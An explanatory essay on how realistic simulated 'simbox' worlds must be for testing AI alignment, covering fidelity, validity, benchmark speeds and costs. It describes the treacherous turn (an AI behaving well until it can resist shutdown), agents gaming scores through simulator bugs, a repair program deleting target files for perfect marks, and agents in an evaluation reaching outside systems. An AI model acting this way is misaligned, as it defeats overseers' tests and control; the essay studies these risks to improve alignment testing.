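# Does a simulated test world for AI need to look like the real one?

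## What is the claim, and in what ways can a simulated world resemble ours?

A test world is a simulated environment in which developers run an AI system to evaluate it. Like carmakers who simulate crashes, they use simulation because real trials cost money, can injure people and are hard to repeat under the same conditions. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such environments, gives the example of a driving system, which would learn inefficiently on public roads and might cause accidents there. Simulation avoids these problems, but the test world differs from deployment, the real use that developers want to learn about. Fidelity is the degree to which the two match in some stated respect.

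Some proposals hold that a simulated world needs very little realism to test alignment, meaning roughly whether an AI system does what people want. If alignment doesn't depend on how the surroundings look, a crude world will work as well as a realistic one, and developers can run it far more often.

### The argument of the 2023 post

A short version of this argument appeared on 21 June 2023 in a post entitled *A way to make solving alignment 10.000 times easier* on LessWrong, an online forum that has long debated the risks of advanced AI. The author wants developers to train and test artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities at least as broad as a person's, entirely inside a closed virtual world that holds no information about ours. They would then watch how it behaves once it has become more powerful than the characters around it. If it kills the characters who give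 it orders, the developers stop the simulation, change their method and start again. The author compares this with SpaceX, which failed to launch its first rocket three times and succeeded on the fourth attempt. An AGI that turned on people in the real world might leave nobody able to try again.

Only one paragraph of the post deals with the appearance of the world. The author wants a world that has few or no bugs and is cheap to run, thinks it can be much simpler than ours, and suggests something like the block-building game Minecraft. Spelled out, the reasoning has six premises:

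1. The test is of whether the agent does what others want.
2. Whether an agent does what others want does not depend on the look or the physics of its world.
3. An agent that succeeds in a very large number of very different situations inside the test world will therefore probably succeed outside it.
4. A simple world costs less to run.
5. A simple world has fewer bugs.
6. The agent does not know that anyone is testing it.

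The support for these is uneven. The author presents the second as an intuition, and for the third gives a round figure, a million successes in a million situations, without a calculation. The author gives no argument for the fourth and fifth, only a wish for low cost and freedom from bugs alongside the suggestion of a simpler world, without explaining how they are connected. "Cheap" is also relative, since the author tells a commenter that a run could cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

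Most of the post is about the sixth premise. The worry behind it is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the treacherous turn. An AI that understands that people will shut it down for bad behaviour has a reason to behave well until it is strong enough to stop them, so good behaviour in a test that it recognises as a test proves little. The author therefore argues that the closed world, or "simbox", must contain no text about our world, no computers, no programming, no mention of AI and none of our religious texts. Religious texts are excluded because an agent that expects a god to judge it might behave well for that reason alone.

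These prohibitions are hard to reconcile with the second premise. A world without computers differs from ours in more than look and physics, because it lacks a whole class of things that a deployed AI would do all day. The author acknowledges the difficulty, listing "distributional shift", a change between the conditions in which a system learned and those it meets later, among seven ways the plan could fail. A commenter objected that such a test reveals little about how an agent would behave once programming is possible. The author replied that an agent which always obeys in a world without programming has probably learned the general habit of doing what people want, and that the test would at least weed out methods that fail even there. The second claim needs much weaker assumptions than the first.

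### Agents, policies and the second premise

Some standard terms make the second premise precise enough to examine. An agent is an AI system that observes a world and acts in it over many steps. Li and colleagues describe the world as a partially observable Markov decision process. At step *t* the world is in some state *s*ₜ, which the agent cannot see directly. The agent takes an action *a*ₜ, and the world moves to a new state *s*ₜ₊₁ with probability *P*(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ). *P* is called the transition function, and it fully describes how the world responds to the agent's actions. A separate observation function, *O*(*o*ₜ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), determines what the agent perceives of the state. A reward function assigns a number *r*ₜ to each combination of state and action.

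The agent chooses actions using its policy π, which assigns a probability π(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ) to each possible action, given the history *h*ₜ of all observations, actions and rewards so far. In current systems the policy is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose numerical settings come from training. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The agent acts, the reward function scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make well-rewarded actions more likely. The algorithm is designed to raise the expected value of *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …, where the discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) makes later rewards count for less.

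Most agents now in use start from a pre-trained language model, a neural network that has learned to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, much of it from the internet. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and use software tools. Li and colleagues deal with agents of this kind, whose actions are mainly text and whose observations are things like web pages or the output of a program. The 2023 post, by contrast, treats pre-training on internet text as unsafe because it teaches the system about human weaknesses and safety tests, and proposes that people and language models write a new library for the simbox instead. The sixth premise therefore describes an agent trained from scratch, whereas a pre-trained model placed in a Minecraft-like world has already learned about Minecraft from its training text.

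In this notation, the second premise is that if we replace *O* (the look) and *P* (the physics) with something much simpler but keep the other characters' wishes, the policy will serve those wishes in both worlds or in neither. The definitions don't guarantee this. The policy works from the history of observations, so a new observation function changes every input it receives. The agent will behave the same way only if training has produced a network that can recognise what somebody wants in both kinds of input and responds to it in the same way.

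The premise is appealing partly because the concept of doing what someone asks doesn't involve physics. A person can do as asked in a kitchen or in a text adventure. But a particular trained network that obeys in one may not obey in the other, and only experiments can show whether it does.

### Cannell's simbox

The word "simbox", short for simulation sandbox, comes from an earlier and much longer proposal, Jacob Cannell's *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022). LOVE stands for "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment". The 2023 post's author adopted the term after learning of it from a commenter. Cannell also wants sealed, low-tech worlds whose inhabitants lack even the concept of a simulation, but he says more about how detailed such worlds should be.

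Cannell expects simboxes to vary widely in complexity. The simplest useful one would be a text role-playing game run by a language model. Each agent would type commands, including things to say to the others, and the model would reply with what that agent perceives. Something like Minecraft would fall in the middle, and the most complex simboxes would resemble the film *The Matrix*, usually with a fantasy setting. Cannell argues that the exact physics matters little in any of these, because intelligent agents learn an approximate model of whatever physics surrounds them, and an intelligent agent can be defined without reference to any particular physics. Designers need to imitate real physics only as far as it makes the world rich enough to develop and evaluate intelligence and alignment.

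Cannell also points out that engineers already test nuclear weapons and cars in simulation. The comparison supports testing in simulation, but not in a loose simulation, because a model of a warhead is useful only if its physics is right. To justify a Minecraft-like world, he still needs the second premise, and the reason for it would be that alignment, unlike an explosion, is largely independent of physics.

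His view of cost differs from the 2023 post's. Like a video game, his simulator would compute only what some agent is observing, in as much detail as that agent needs, so the cost would grow with the number of observers and hardly at all with the size or complexity of the world. He expects the world to cost little compared with the AI inside it. If so, the fourth premise is true but not very important, because plain graphics reduce only the smaller part of the total cost.

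The two proposals also draw different conclusions from a successful test. In the 2023 post, people release the agent that passes. Cannell mainly evaluates architectures, that is, designs for a mind together with the way it learns. Most agents live and die in the simbox, and once a design has a good record there, developers train a final version of it outside. This difference affects how much the look of the simulated world matters. By Cannell's own account, an agent that grew up in a cartoon world would be able to see only a cartoon reality, so it would be poorly equipped to see our world if it were released. A new agent of the same design, raised in our world, would have learned to see it, but it would still be uncertain whether its altruism had developed as it did in its cartoon predecessors.

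Cannell does want the simulated world to reproduce the kind of choice a real AGI might face between our interests and its own. Panels of human judges would score agents in situations where their actions matter a great deal to others, and the agents would get no feedback from the judges. In the most ambitious version, one agent gains enormous magical power. It can give up its life to resurrect all the others and empower them permanently, or it can keep power over the world at their expense. Magic replaces technology throughout. It gives agents a hard intellectual puzzle with practical rewards, and it lets designers include counterparts of doomsday weapons without including computers.

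Cannell writes in a note that high fidelity is probably not that important, but he means how precisely an agent's alignment captures the goals of others, not how closely the simulated world resembles ours. His reason is a quantity called empowerment, which *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, a later commentary, loosely defines as "having lots of options in the future". Technically, it is the mutual information between an agent's actions and its future observations, or how much one could tell about what the agent will see from knowing what it does. A prisoner has little empowerment because his cell will look the same tomorrow whatever he does today, while someone with money, health and allies has a lot. Almost any long-term goal is easier to reach with more empowerment, so an agent that protects other people's empowerment will serve most of their goals without a detailed model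 of them.

This helps the case for simple worlds only indirectly. If an agent need not learn the particulars of human values, the test world need not contain them, and its villagers can want food and safety without having views on privacy or inheritance. How far this argument holds is open to dispute. *Blog post review* (2022), an assessment of Cannell's proposal on a personal blog, accepts that empowerment may account for more than 95 per cent of human activity but doubts that an AI maximising its estimate of a person's empowerment would help that person. *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, in discussing human drives, warns that an approximation to empowerment tends to diverge from actual empowerment in new environments. If gold buys everything in the test world, for example, an agent that gives people gold will behave the same as one that protects their options, so the test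 cannot distinguish between them.

### Four kinds of fidelity

The word "realistic" is too imprecise here, a problem virtual reality researchers have also had for years. *The Interaction Fidelity Model* (Bonfert, Steinicke and colleagues, 2024) defines fidelity as how accurately a reproduction matches its original, and realism as the special case in which the original is the real world. For example, the swords in the game *Beat Saber* are faithful to the lightsabers of *Star Wars* but unrealistic. The paper found that earlier writers had used the single term "interaction fidelity" for things as different as the quality of the graphics, the presence of gravity and the ability to hold a dialogue. Its own scheme has eight components, but several describe a human body and the devices attached to it, so they have little application to an AI that receives its observations as data. An older division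 reported in the paper is closer to what AI testing needs. It separates physical fidelity (whether a simulation looks, sounds and feels right) from functional fidelity (whether it acts right) and psychological fidelity (whether it produces the stress or fear of the real situation).

It is useful to distinguish four kinds of fidelity in test worlds. Visual fidelity is a match in appearance, such as textures, lighting and camera view, and belongs to the observation function in the notation above. Dynamic fidelity is a match in how the world responds to actions, including both physics and the replies of software tools, and belongs to the transition function. Task fidelity is a match in the decisions, information, temptations and trade-offs that the agent faces. No single function captures it, because it depends on which actions are open to the agent, what it can find out and what it stands to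 gain. Social fidelity is a match in the behaviour of the people and other agents in the world. It is also part of the transition function, because everybody else is part of the environment from one agent's standpoint, but it has its own name because a simulation can model people accurately and physics poorly, or the reverse.

All four are relative to a deployment. In the 2023 post, an imagined agent has to run a bakery business at a profit while staying aligned with the human characters, so the example deployment here is a real bakery with an AI in charge of the ovens, the orders and the staff. Three possible test worlds for this deployment compare as follows.

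| | Photorealistic bakery, no people, nothing moves | Text negotiation with a skilled flour merchant | Minecraft-like bakery with people playing staff and customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual fidelity | High | None | Low |
| Dynamic fidelity | Low | Low: nothing bakes or spoils | Low: a few fixed recipes |
| Task fidelity | Low: nothing to decide | Partial: one of the manager's many decisions | Fairly high, if profit and the owner's wishes can conflict |
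| Social fidelity | None | High, for one relationship | High, if the players behave as staff and customers would |

The first of these worlds would look the most impressive but reveal the least about whether the agent does what its owner wants. The third is close to what the 2023 post proposes, and it is not low-fidelity in every respect. The author wants trained people to play characters, give orders and change their minds. They would even insult other AIs, lie to them and shut them down, to test whether the agent stays loyal after watching this. Simpler graphics and physics would not reduce the need for these people.

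Cannell and his reviewer disagree about how much social fidelity is enough. *Blog post review* suggests that a small village would expose many types of psychopathy, but that only a larger society would show how an agent treats outsiders. The reviewer's biggest worry is that simboxes will not get enough computing power for a sufficiently realistic environment. Cannell has answered that a sizeable population requires almost no extra computing power, because efficient training runs many agents at once anyway, and that simple background characters need very little. The reviewer remained sceptical, and neither put a number on how much fidelity is enough.

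Dynamic fidelity is useful for a reason unrelated to resemblance, because a world with bodies and objects makes some kinds of misconduct easy to score automatically. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *How would you use video gamey tech to help with AI safety* notes that it is hard to judge whether a block of text violated another player's values, but trivial to judge whether an agent stamped on another player's head. The same contributor doubts that detailed physics is worth using over a gridworld, a flat board of squares on which agents move.

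There is no settled way to measure how closely a simulated world resembles ours. Li and colleagues find that methods for checking whether an environment works correctly are well established, but that there is still little research on how to evaluate its fidelity, diversity or complexity.

### Three kinds of validity

Fidelity is a property of the simulated world, and is separate from whether a test result means anything. Psychologists have useful terms for the second question. Construct validity is whether a test measures what its makers say it measures. Predictive validity is whether its results predict results in deployment. External validity is whether a finding holds for other settings, agents and times.

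The first and sixth premises of the 2023 post concern construct validity, since an agent that knows it is being observed may be showing caution rather than obedience. The second premise is a claim of external validity across settings, and the third is a claim of predictive validity. Cannell's plan to judge designs by their offspring adds a claim of external validity across agents.

The two proposals also differ on the construct itself. The 2023 post proposes an AI that follows orders, accepts correction and asks permission when appropriate, and leaves the refusal of harmful orders for later. Cannell defines alignment as the degree to which one agent steers the world in the direction that others would steer it if they could, and he scores altruism. An agent that burns down a village on command would score well on obedience and badly on altruism, while one that helps the villagers but ignores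 every instruction might do the opposite. Two teams using these different measures could therefore run the same agent in the same Minecraft-like world and truthfully report opposite results.

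## How have researchers used simple worlds, and how cheap are they?

AI researchers had run agents in crude worlds such as Minecraft for years before the 2023 post proposed testing alignment in them. Most wanted to study one skill, such as planning or navigation, and chose a world that left out as much else as possible. Their work gives a good idea of what a plain world can contain. We can also use the speeds and running costs of these worlds to check the fourth premise, that a simple world costs less to run.

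### What each kind of world isolates

Simulators range from near-photorealistic 3D rooms to worlds that exist only as text. *A Systematic Survey of Text Worlds as Embodied Natural Language Environments* (Jansen, 2021) describes a trade-off in which simulators with richer visuals usually let an agent do fewer things. Adding an object to a 3D simulator requires a 3D model, which a research team may not have the skills to make. Adding an action that the physics engine doesn't already support, such as sawing, can take a lot of programming. 3D simulators therefore tend to offer movement and one or a few commands for handling objects, while text worlds typically accept dozens of verbs and thousands of verb-object combinations.

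Gridworlds are flat boards, usually no more than a few dozen squares on a side. In the simplest ones, an agent can only turn left, turn right and move forward. BabyAI, a gridworld from 2018, adds written instructions such as "put a ball next to the blue door" and draws everything in simple shapes, which shortens training. Because there is little to see and the controls are easy, an agent that fails there probably has trouble with navigation, memory or following the instruction.

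Text worlds have no images. In *Zork*, a text adventure from 1979 that researchers often use as a benchmark (a standard test for comparing systems), the player reads that the windows of a white house are barred and types "go north". Such games let researchers study language and multi-step reasoning without requiring a system to recognise objects in images. They also take little work to write. For example, Inform7, a programming language for text adventures, accepts the sentence "The Apple is edible" as code.

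Jansen also describes an experiment on moving from one level of the scale to another. It used ALFWorld, which presents the same household as text and in 3D. Agents that first practised on the text version completed the 3D tasks faster than agents that trained on both versions together. Some of what they learned therefore did not depend on how the house looked, which gives the second premise some support. But they still needed 3D training to connect the words with what they saw, and the skill they carried over was housework, so the experiment is only weak evidence about whether obedience would carry over.

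Games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, are simple in a different way. The agent gets the screen image and the score, and its only controls are a joystick and a button. Because dozens of games share this interface, researchers can check whether one learning method works on all of them.

NetHack, a dungeon game from the 1980s, draws its world with letters and punctuation marks but gives the player nearly 100 actions. It generates a new dungeon for every game, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a map. But the full game requires many skills, and an agent that dies may have lacked any of them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) presents MiniHack, a sandbox that lets researchers build new tasks from parts of NetHack. In one example, a few lines of code draw two rivers of lava, water or ice, place two monsters at random, turn 5 per cent of the floor into trees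 and add a staircase. Researchers can generate any number of variants of a problem this way and test whether an agent has learned to solve the problem or only one version of it.

Crafter is a two-dimensional imitation of Minecraft in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. Craftax combines Crafter with ideas from NetHack and has nine floors of increasingly dangerous enemies. It tests whether an agent can explore and whether it can plan over many thousands of steps. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (Al Omari, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) extended it to several agents. By then, the best single agent had averaged only 18 per cent of the maximum reward.

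Minecraft sits between gridworlds and realistic 3D simulators. Its world is made of large blocks, so new objects are much easier to build than in a photorealistic simulator. Researchers use it mainly through Malmo (2016), which lets a program play the game, and MineRL (2019), which also supplies training data. Jansen values the game for studying tasks in which an agent combines things it made earlier. But he rates transfer to real environments as limited for block worlds, gridworlds and text worlds, and reserves "possible transfer" for realistic 3D simulators used in robotics.

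### What a Minecraft-like world keeps and leaves out

The Dash & Dine contest is close to the bakery example. It is part of *PillagerBench* (Schipper, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a set of Minecraft contests between teams of language-model agents. Two teams of two agents run small farms, prepare food and hand it in for points. A cake requires wheat, eggs, milk and sugar cane, so an agent has to complete a series of smaller jobs before making one. Baking a potato takes ten seconds in a furnace. Each team can score with only three kinds of food, so it has to decide early whether to make something quick or a pumpkin pie, which takes more work but earns more points.

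What a player should do also depends on the other players. The rival team may dig up the melons and pumpkins and plant beetroot instead, and a team that relied on pumpkin pie then needs a new plan. Al Omari and colleagues built Craftax-Coop, a cooperative game in which players depend on one another. Only the Forager can collect food and water, only the Miner can make pickaxes, and both need the Warrior's help against stronger enemies. Players can trade, hurt each other by accident and revive a dead teammate. Each sees only its own surroundings and possessions and a few facts about its teammates, so it has to act on partial information, like a manager who can't be in the shop and the storeroom at once.

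The physics is much poorer. Jansen notes that block worlds cannot easily represent even turning an object by less than 90 degrees. A cake in Minecraft comes from a fixed recipe, so nobody can burn it, use stale eggs or give a customer food poisoning. The game also has no courts, banks, employers or health inspectors unless the experimenters add them. Some researchers have added a little of this. Schipper and colleagues mention an earlier project in which Minecraft agents with different goals negotiated contracts. Time is also compressed. A match in PillagerBench lasts two minutes, and its designers made crops regrow very quickly to fit. An agent cannot build a reputation over years, or break a promise after everybody has forgotten it. Most of what people want from one another, including privacy, dignity and care in old age, has no counterpart in the game's rules.

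What the game leaves out also depends on how the agent connects to it. PillagerBench sends agents text that lists nearby blocks, the distance to each creature and the contents of their own inventory. The agents respond with code that can call ready-made functions such as "mine a block" or "give an item to a player". CrossHA, an agent from *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025), receives only first-person images of 360 by 640 pixels and plays with a simulated mouse and keyboard. In the notation of the previous section, the two setups have almost the same transition function but very different observation functions, so a Minecraft test can measure how well an agent reads text or how well it interprets images.

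The scoring matters more for alignment than either of these. In PillagerBench, a team's payoff is its own points minus its opponents' points, so sabotage raises the payoff, and an agent that held back out of sympathy for its rivals would score lower. Success in the game can conflict with other people's wishes, but this benchmark doesn't measure how an agent resolves that conflict. Researchers who want to test an agent's conduct have to write their own tasks and scoring rules, and some have done so in gridworlds and other simple settings.

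### How well current agents do

Early Minecraft agents, such as OpenAI's VPT, learned from video and controlled the game one movement at a time. VPT trained on a large amount of recorded play, then improved through reinforcement learning. Voyager, a later agent, used a language model to write programs that played the game. CrossHA starts from a model that processes both images and text, and learns to choose at each step between detailed mouse movements and broader commands. He and colleagues tested it on more than 800 tasks, which involve mining blocks, crafting items and killing creatures, and reported the best results to date. The final reinforcement learning used only 30 tasks, although the model had already trained on recorded play. This is good evidence that skill in Minecraft transfers to new Minecraft tasks. But all the tasks share the same physics and visual style, so the result doesn't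 show how the agent would perform in another world.

ARC-AGI-3 ranks all agents by a single score, unlike Minecraft, where research groups set different tasks and use different connections to the game. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs contests in machine reasoning, released this set of puzzle games in March 2026 (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Their worlds are visually very simple. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in 16 colours, and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and don't use green to mean "go". Nobody tells the player the goal, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people.

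The designers kept the picture simple so that the difficulty would lie in reasoning rather than perception, and at first they succeeded. People could solve every game, while the leading AI systems scored below 1 per cent in March 2026. Scores then rose very fast. ARC Prize's results page lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at 7.78 per cent in early July and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 30.16 per cent two weeks later. By November the scores were 100 per cent for GPT-6.2, 99.09 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels.

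These scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes observations to a model and sends its actions back to the world. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. A "provider adapter" preserves the model's own reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the conversation when it becomes long. The two can give very different results for the same model, as figures from ARC Prize and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, show:

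| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2 per cent. OpenAI's engineers had seen the same effect in July, when GPT-5.6 did badly on ARC-AGI-3 although it had solved a long-standing problem in mathematics and finished *Pokémon FireRed*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how they fixed this by retaining the model's reasoning and condensing long conversations. GPT-5.6 then completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. Memory can matter more than deliberate reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 per cent through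 the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none".

The games kept the same look and rules across these runs, but the harness changed how much of the history *h*ₜ reached the policy. The same could happen in an alignment test. If the harness drops the villagers' orders from the agent's memory, the agent will look disobedient, even if the village is simple and well made.

Near-perfect scores also don't mean that the leading models could now handle any plain world. According to R&D World, ARC Prize itself pointed out that its games are bounded, with a limited number of possibilities, and deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. A world with people in it is neither, since people may change their minds or want something no designer thought of.

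### Solving one task or comparing methods

Whether a crude world is adequate can depend on its purpose. *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL*, a blog post about reinforcement learning (RL), illustrates this with a misunderstanding. The author suggested building a simulator for a project on wireless networks. A collaborator objected that modelling how the radio waves reflect would take a huge research effort. He had in mind a "digital twin", a replica so accurate that a policy trained in it could go straight into the real network. The author wanted only a "vibe simulator", the post's term for one good enough to show whether the method of collecting data, training and evaluating works at all. Engineers then throw away the policy trained in it and apply the method again to data from the real system.

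The 2023 post's plan to release the agent that passes requires a digital twin, at least for testing obedience. Cannell would keep only the design, so a vibe simulator might be enough. But the blog post claims only that such a simulator can rule out methods that had no chance of working, and doesn't guarantee that the remaining methods will work in reality. This is close to the weaker of the 2023 post's two claims, that a test in a simple world would weed out bad methods.

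Whatever it looks like, a vibe simulator must also reproduce the limits under which engineers will work in reality. The program Go-Explore mastered the difficult Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* by returning the game to situations it had reached before, and researchers argued about whether this was cheating. According to the blog post, that depends on the application. Engineers can reset an accurate digital twin as often as they like, but they can't reset a real power grid. For alignment, the equivalent limit is probably supervision. If developers can read every thought and replay every decision in the test world but will see only a sample of what the final agent does, they have tested a different method from the one they'll use.

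Atari, Craftax and ARC-AGI-3 are benchmarks, so they are even further from any particular deployment. Researchers use them to compare methods and don't expect to deploy the best Atari player. The blog post raises the concern that the field has tuned its methods to a few popular benchmarks. Al Omari and colleagues found signs of this when they tried existing methods on Craftax. In some settings, agents that each learned independently did better than a popular method designed for groups. An alignment method that developers refine over hundreds of runs in one Minecraft-like village could become specialised in the same way.

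### How fast the worlds run

Speed matters most when an agent learns by trial and error, because it may need hundreds of millions of steps. The figures below show how widely simple worlds differ in speed, but the comparison is rough because the figures are of several kinds.

| World | Steps per second | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Craftax with three cooperating agents | About 80,000 | Measured, training included |
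| Craftax with four agents | About 73,000 | Measured, training included |
| ARC-AGI-3 | At least 1,000 | Designers' goal for the game engine |
| Minecraft | 20 | Normal pace of the game |

Al Omari and colleagues ran Craftax for 250 million steps with four agents in 57 minutes on a single L40S, a graphics chip for data centres. One copy of Minecraft running at normal speed would need nearly five months for that many steps. Developers can speed up the game's clock or run many copies, but each copy needs its own computing resources.

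Part of the difference comes from drawing the picture. Griddly, a toolkit for building gridworlds, can show the same game in three ways, and Jansen reports that detailed images are slowest, simple shapes are faster and text characters are fastest. NetHack has this advantage because it has always used text characters. Applying the game's rules also takes time. Minecraft must track a large 3D landscape with its plants and animals, while a gridworld may only have to check whether the next square is empty.

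The largest speed gain in Craftax comes from running the world on the same graphics chip as the neural network that plays it. Most games run on a computer's main processor, so the computer has to send data between the two chips at every step. Craftax avoids this because it is written in JAX, a programming tool for numerical work on graphics chips. The chip can also advance thousands of copies of the world at once. This doesn't depend on crude graphics, but a world with few and regular rules is much easier to rewrite in this form than the whole of Minecraft. Adding agents slowed training, which fits Cannell's expectation that the computation needed would grow with the number of observers.

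Speed helps the designers of a world as well. The ARC Prize Foundation first built its games in Unity, a commercial game engine, but found it too heavy and slow to revise them as quickly as the team wanted. Its own engine is written in Python. Once a large model is playing, though, the world rarely has to run at full speed. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that the organisers of an early ARC-AGI-3 contest capped all entries at ten steps per second in the final runs, a hundredth of the engine's minimum target. Each entry had eight hours for three games, which still allowed 96,000 steps per game.

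### What 10,000 episodes would cost

Cannell expects the world to cost little compared with the AI inside it, and current prices make this easy to check. Suppose that GPT-6.2 Astra plays 10,000 episodes of 500 decisions each. Before each decision it reads 500 new tokens (a token is a short word or part of a longer one) about what it can see, along with 5,000 tokens of earlier history. It then writes 200 tokens of reasoning and commands. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives the prices per million tokens as $8 for new input, $0.40 for cached input, which the provider has stored from an earlier request, and $40 for output. One decision therefore costs:

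- new input: 500 × $8 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.004
- cached history: 5,000 × $0.40 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.002
- output: 200 × $40 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.008

The total is $0.014 per decision, $7 per episode and $70,000 for the whole test.

The world has to compute 5 million steps. At the measured speed of Craftax with four agents, this takes a little over a minute and costs about 19 cents, assuming a deliberately high rent of $10 an hour for the graphics chip. Even a world a thousand times slower would cost only $190. Minecraft would be more expensive, because the computer has to keep the game running while the model computes each decision. If each decision takes five seconds and each copy of the game occupies a machine that rents for $1 an hour, the world costs about $7,000, or a tenth of what the model costs. Cannell's remark holds in all of these cases, though by a much smaller margin in Minecraft.

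Running a model can cost far more than in this example. GPT-6 Astra's run through the adapter cost $18,817, and its best run on the standard harness cost $26,098. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports 55 games in the test set, so the cheaper run cost about $340 per game. At that rate, 10,000 games would cost $3.4 million and a million games $340 million. The 2023 post's author wanted a million successes and was prepared to spend hundreds of millions of dollars. That budget may have been roughly right, but nearly all of it would pay for the agent.

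More reasoning can also reduce costs. On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra cost $48,090 at medium reasoning effort and $26,098 at the maximum, because it solved the games in fewer actions. The Next Web reports that the adapter used 49 per cent fewer tokens on puzzles that both harnesses solved. He and colleagues included token use in CrossHA's training objective, which is the expected value of *r* − λ*l*, where *r* is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 if it fails, *l* is the number of tokens it has produced, and λ sets the penalty for each token. All these savings come from the agent or its harness, with the world unchanged.

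A simpler world still saves money in some cases, most clearly when a small policy needs a great deal of practice. The networks that learn to play Craftax are tiny compared with a language model, so a slow world would take up most of the running time. A single copy of a game running at 1,000 steps per second would need almost three days, excluding training time, to run the 250 million steps that Craftax completes in under an hour.

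A simpler world can also give the agent less to process. Craftax provides each observation either as an image, which consists of 42,900 numbers, or as a list of 8,465 numbers that describe the surroundings directly. In the language model example above, if a more detailed world needed 2,000 tokens per observation instead of 500, the price of a decision would rise from $0.014 to $0.026 and the whole test would cost $130,000, even without counting the longer history. A simple world may therefore be worth using for its short descriptions, although it saves almost nothing on the simulation itself.

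Human labour is harder to reduce. Simple graphics spare a team the work of 3D modelling, but the ARC Prize Foundation still needed an in-house game studio, and found that thinking of new games was often harder than programming them. It also had to test every game with human players. The human players in the 2023 post's plan would need wages too. With one player per episode, earning $20 an hour for half an hour, wages for the 10,000 episodes would total $100,000, more than the model costs in the example.

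## Can a test world be free of bugs, and what do bugs do to a test?

Here, a bug is any way in which the world or its scoring departs from what the designers intended. The fifth premise of the 2023 post, that a simple world has fewer bugs, is plausible because programmers have fewer places to make mistakes in a shorter program. But the post's author wants few or no bugs, and even a single bug can spoil a test.

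Bugs can do three kinds of harm. They can corrupt the score, making an agent look better or worse than it is. They can reveal that the world is artificial, as when a villager walks through a wall, and an agent that notices may behave differently. They can also let the agent affect something outside the test, such as files on the computer that runs it. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation reached outside systems, according to an August report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

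### Why training finds bugs that players miss

Training searches for policies that score highly. Let *V*(π) be how well a policy π does what the designers want, and *E*(π) the error that bugs add to its score. The search is based only on the total, *S*(π) = *V*(π) + *E*(π), so it will raise *E* as readily as *V*. *E* is often easier to raise. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) note in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than achieving the intended result.

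Training also runs many more episodes than a human tester could play. If one episode in a million triggers a certain bug by chance, a tester who plays 1,000 episodes has a 0.1 per cent chance of seeing it. In 380 million episodes, chance alone would trigger it about 380 times, and each time it raises the score, the algorithm makes the actions that led to it more likely. People also walk around a wall because they assume it is solid, while an untrained network has no such assumption and may try wriggling against it.

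The figure of 380 million comes from *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), in which OpenAI researchers built a game of hide-and-seek for two teams of simple round agents in a simulated space with walls, ramps and movable boxes. The hiders scored 1 if they were all out of sight and −1 if a seeker saw any of them, and the seekers scored the opposite. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders were building shelters from boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to get in, and 10 million later the hiders had learned to lock the ramps in place at the edge of the play area.

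The researchers expected this to be the last stage, but by 380 million episodes the seekers had learned to climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and "surf" it to the shelter. This worked because the movement rule let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, so an agent that held on to the box beneath it moved the box too. The researchers describe the physics engine, the software that calculates how objects move, as high-fidelity. But the loophole came from the movement rule, so a more accurate model of boxes and ramps would not have closed it.

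Lehman and colleagues collected similar cases from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms. These algorithms make many random variants of a design, keep those with the highest scores and repeat the process.

| Setting | What the designers wanted | What they got | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated swimmers | Creatures that swim | Creatures that twitched small body parts and shot through the water | The simulator calculated motion in steps, and with fast motion the errors built up into free energy |
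| Soft robots | Bodies that walk | Tiny bodies that vibrated across the floor | Small bodies got coarser time steps, sank into the floor and bounced out |
| Aircraft landing on a carrier | Gentle but rapid braking | Enormous braking force | The force was too large a number to store and rolled over to zero |
| Robots in the game NERO | Walking around walls | Wiggling up and over them | A little-known fault in the game engine |
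| Automatic program repair | Output that matched a set of target files | A program that deleted the target files | The scoring gave full marks when the files were missing |

In the last case, the program changed files it should not have been able to reach, which gave perfect scores to all the other candidates as well.

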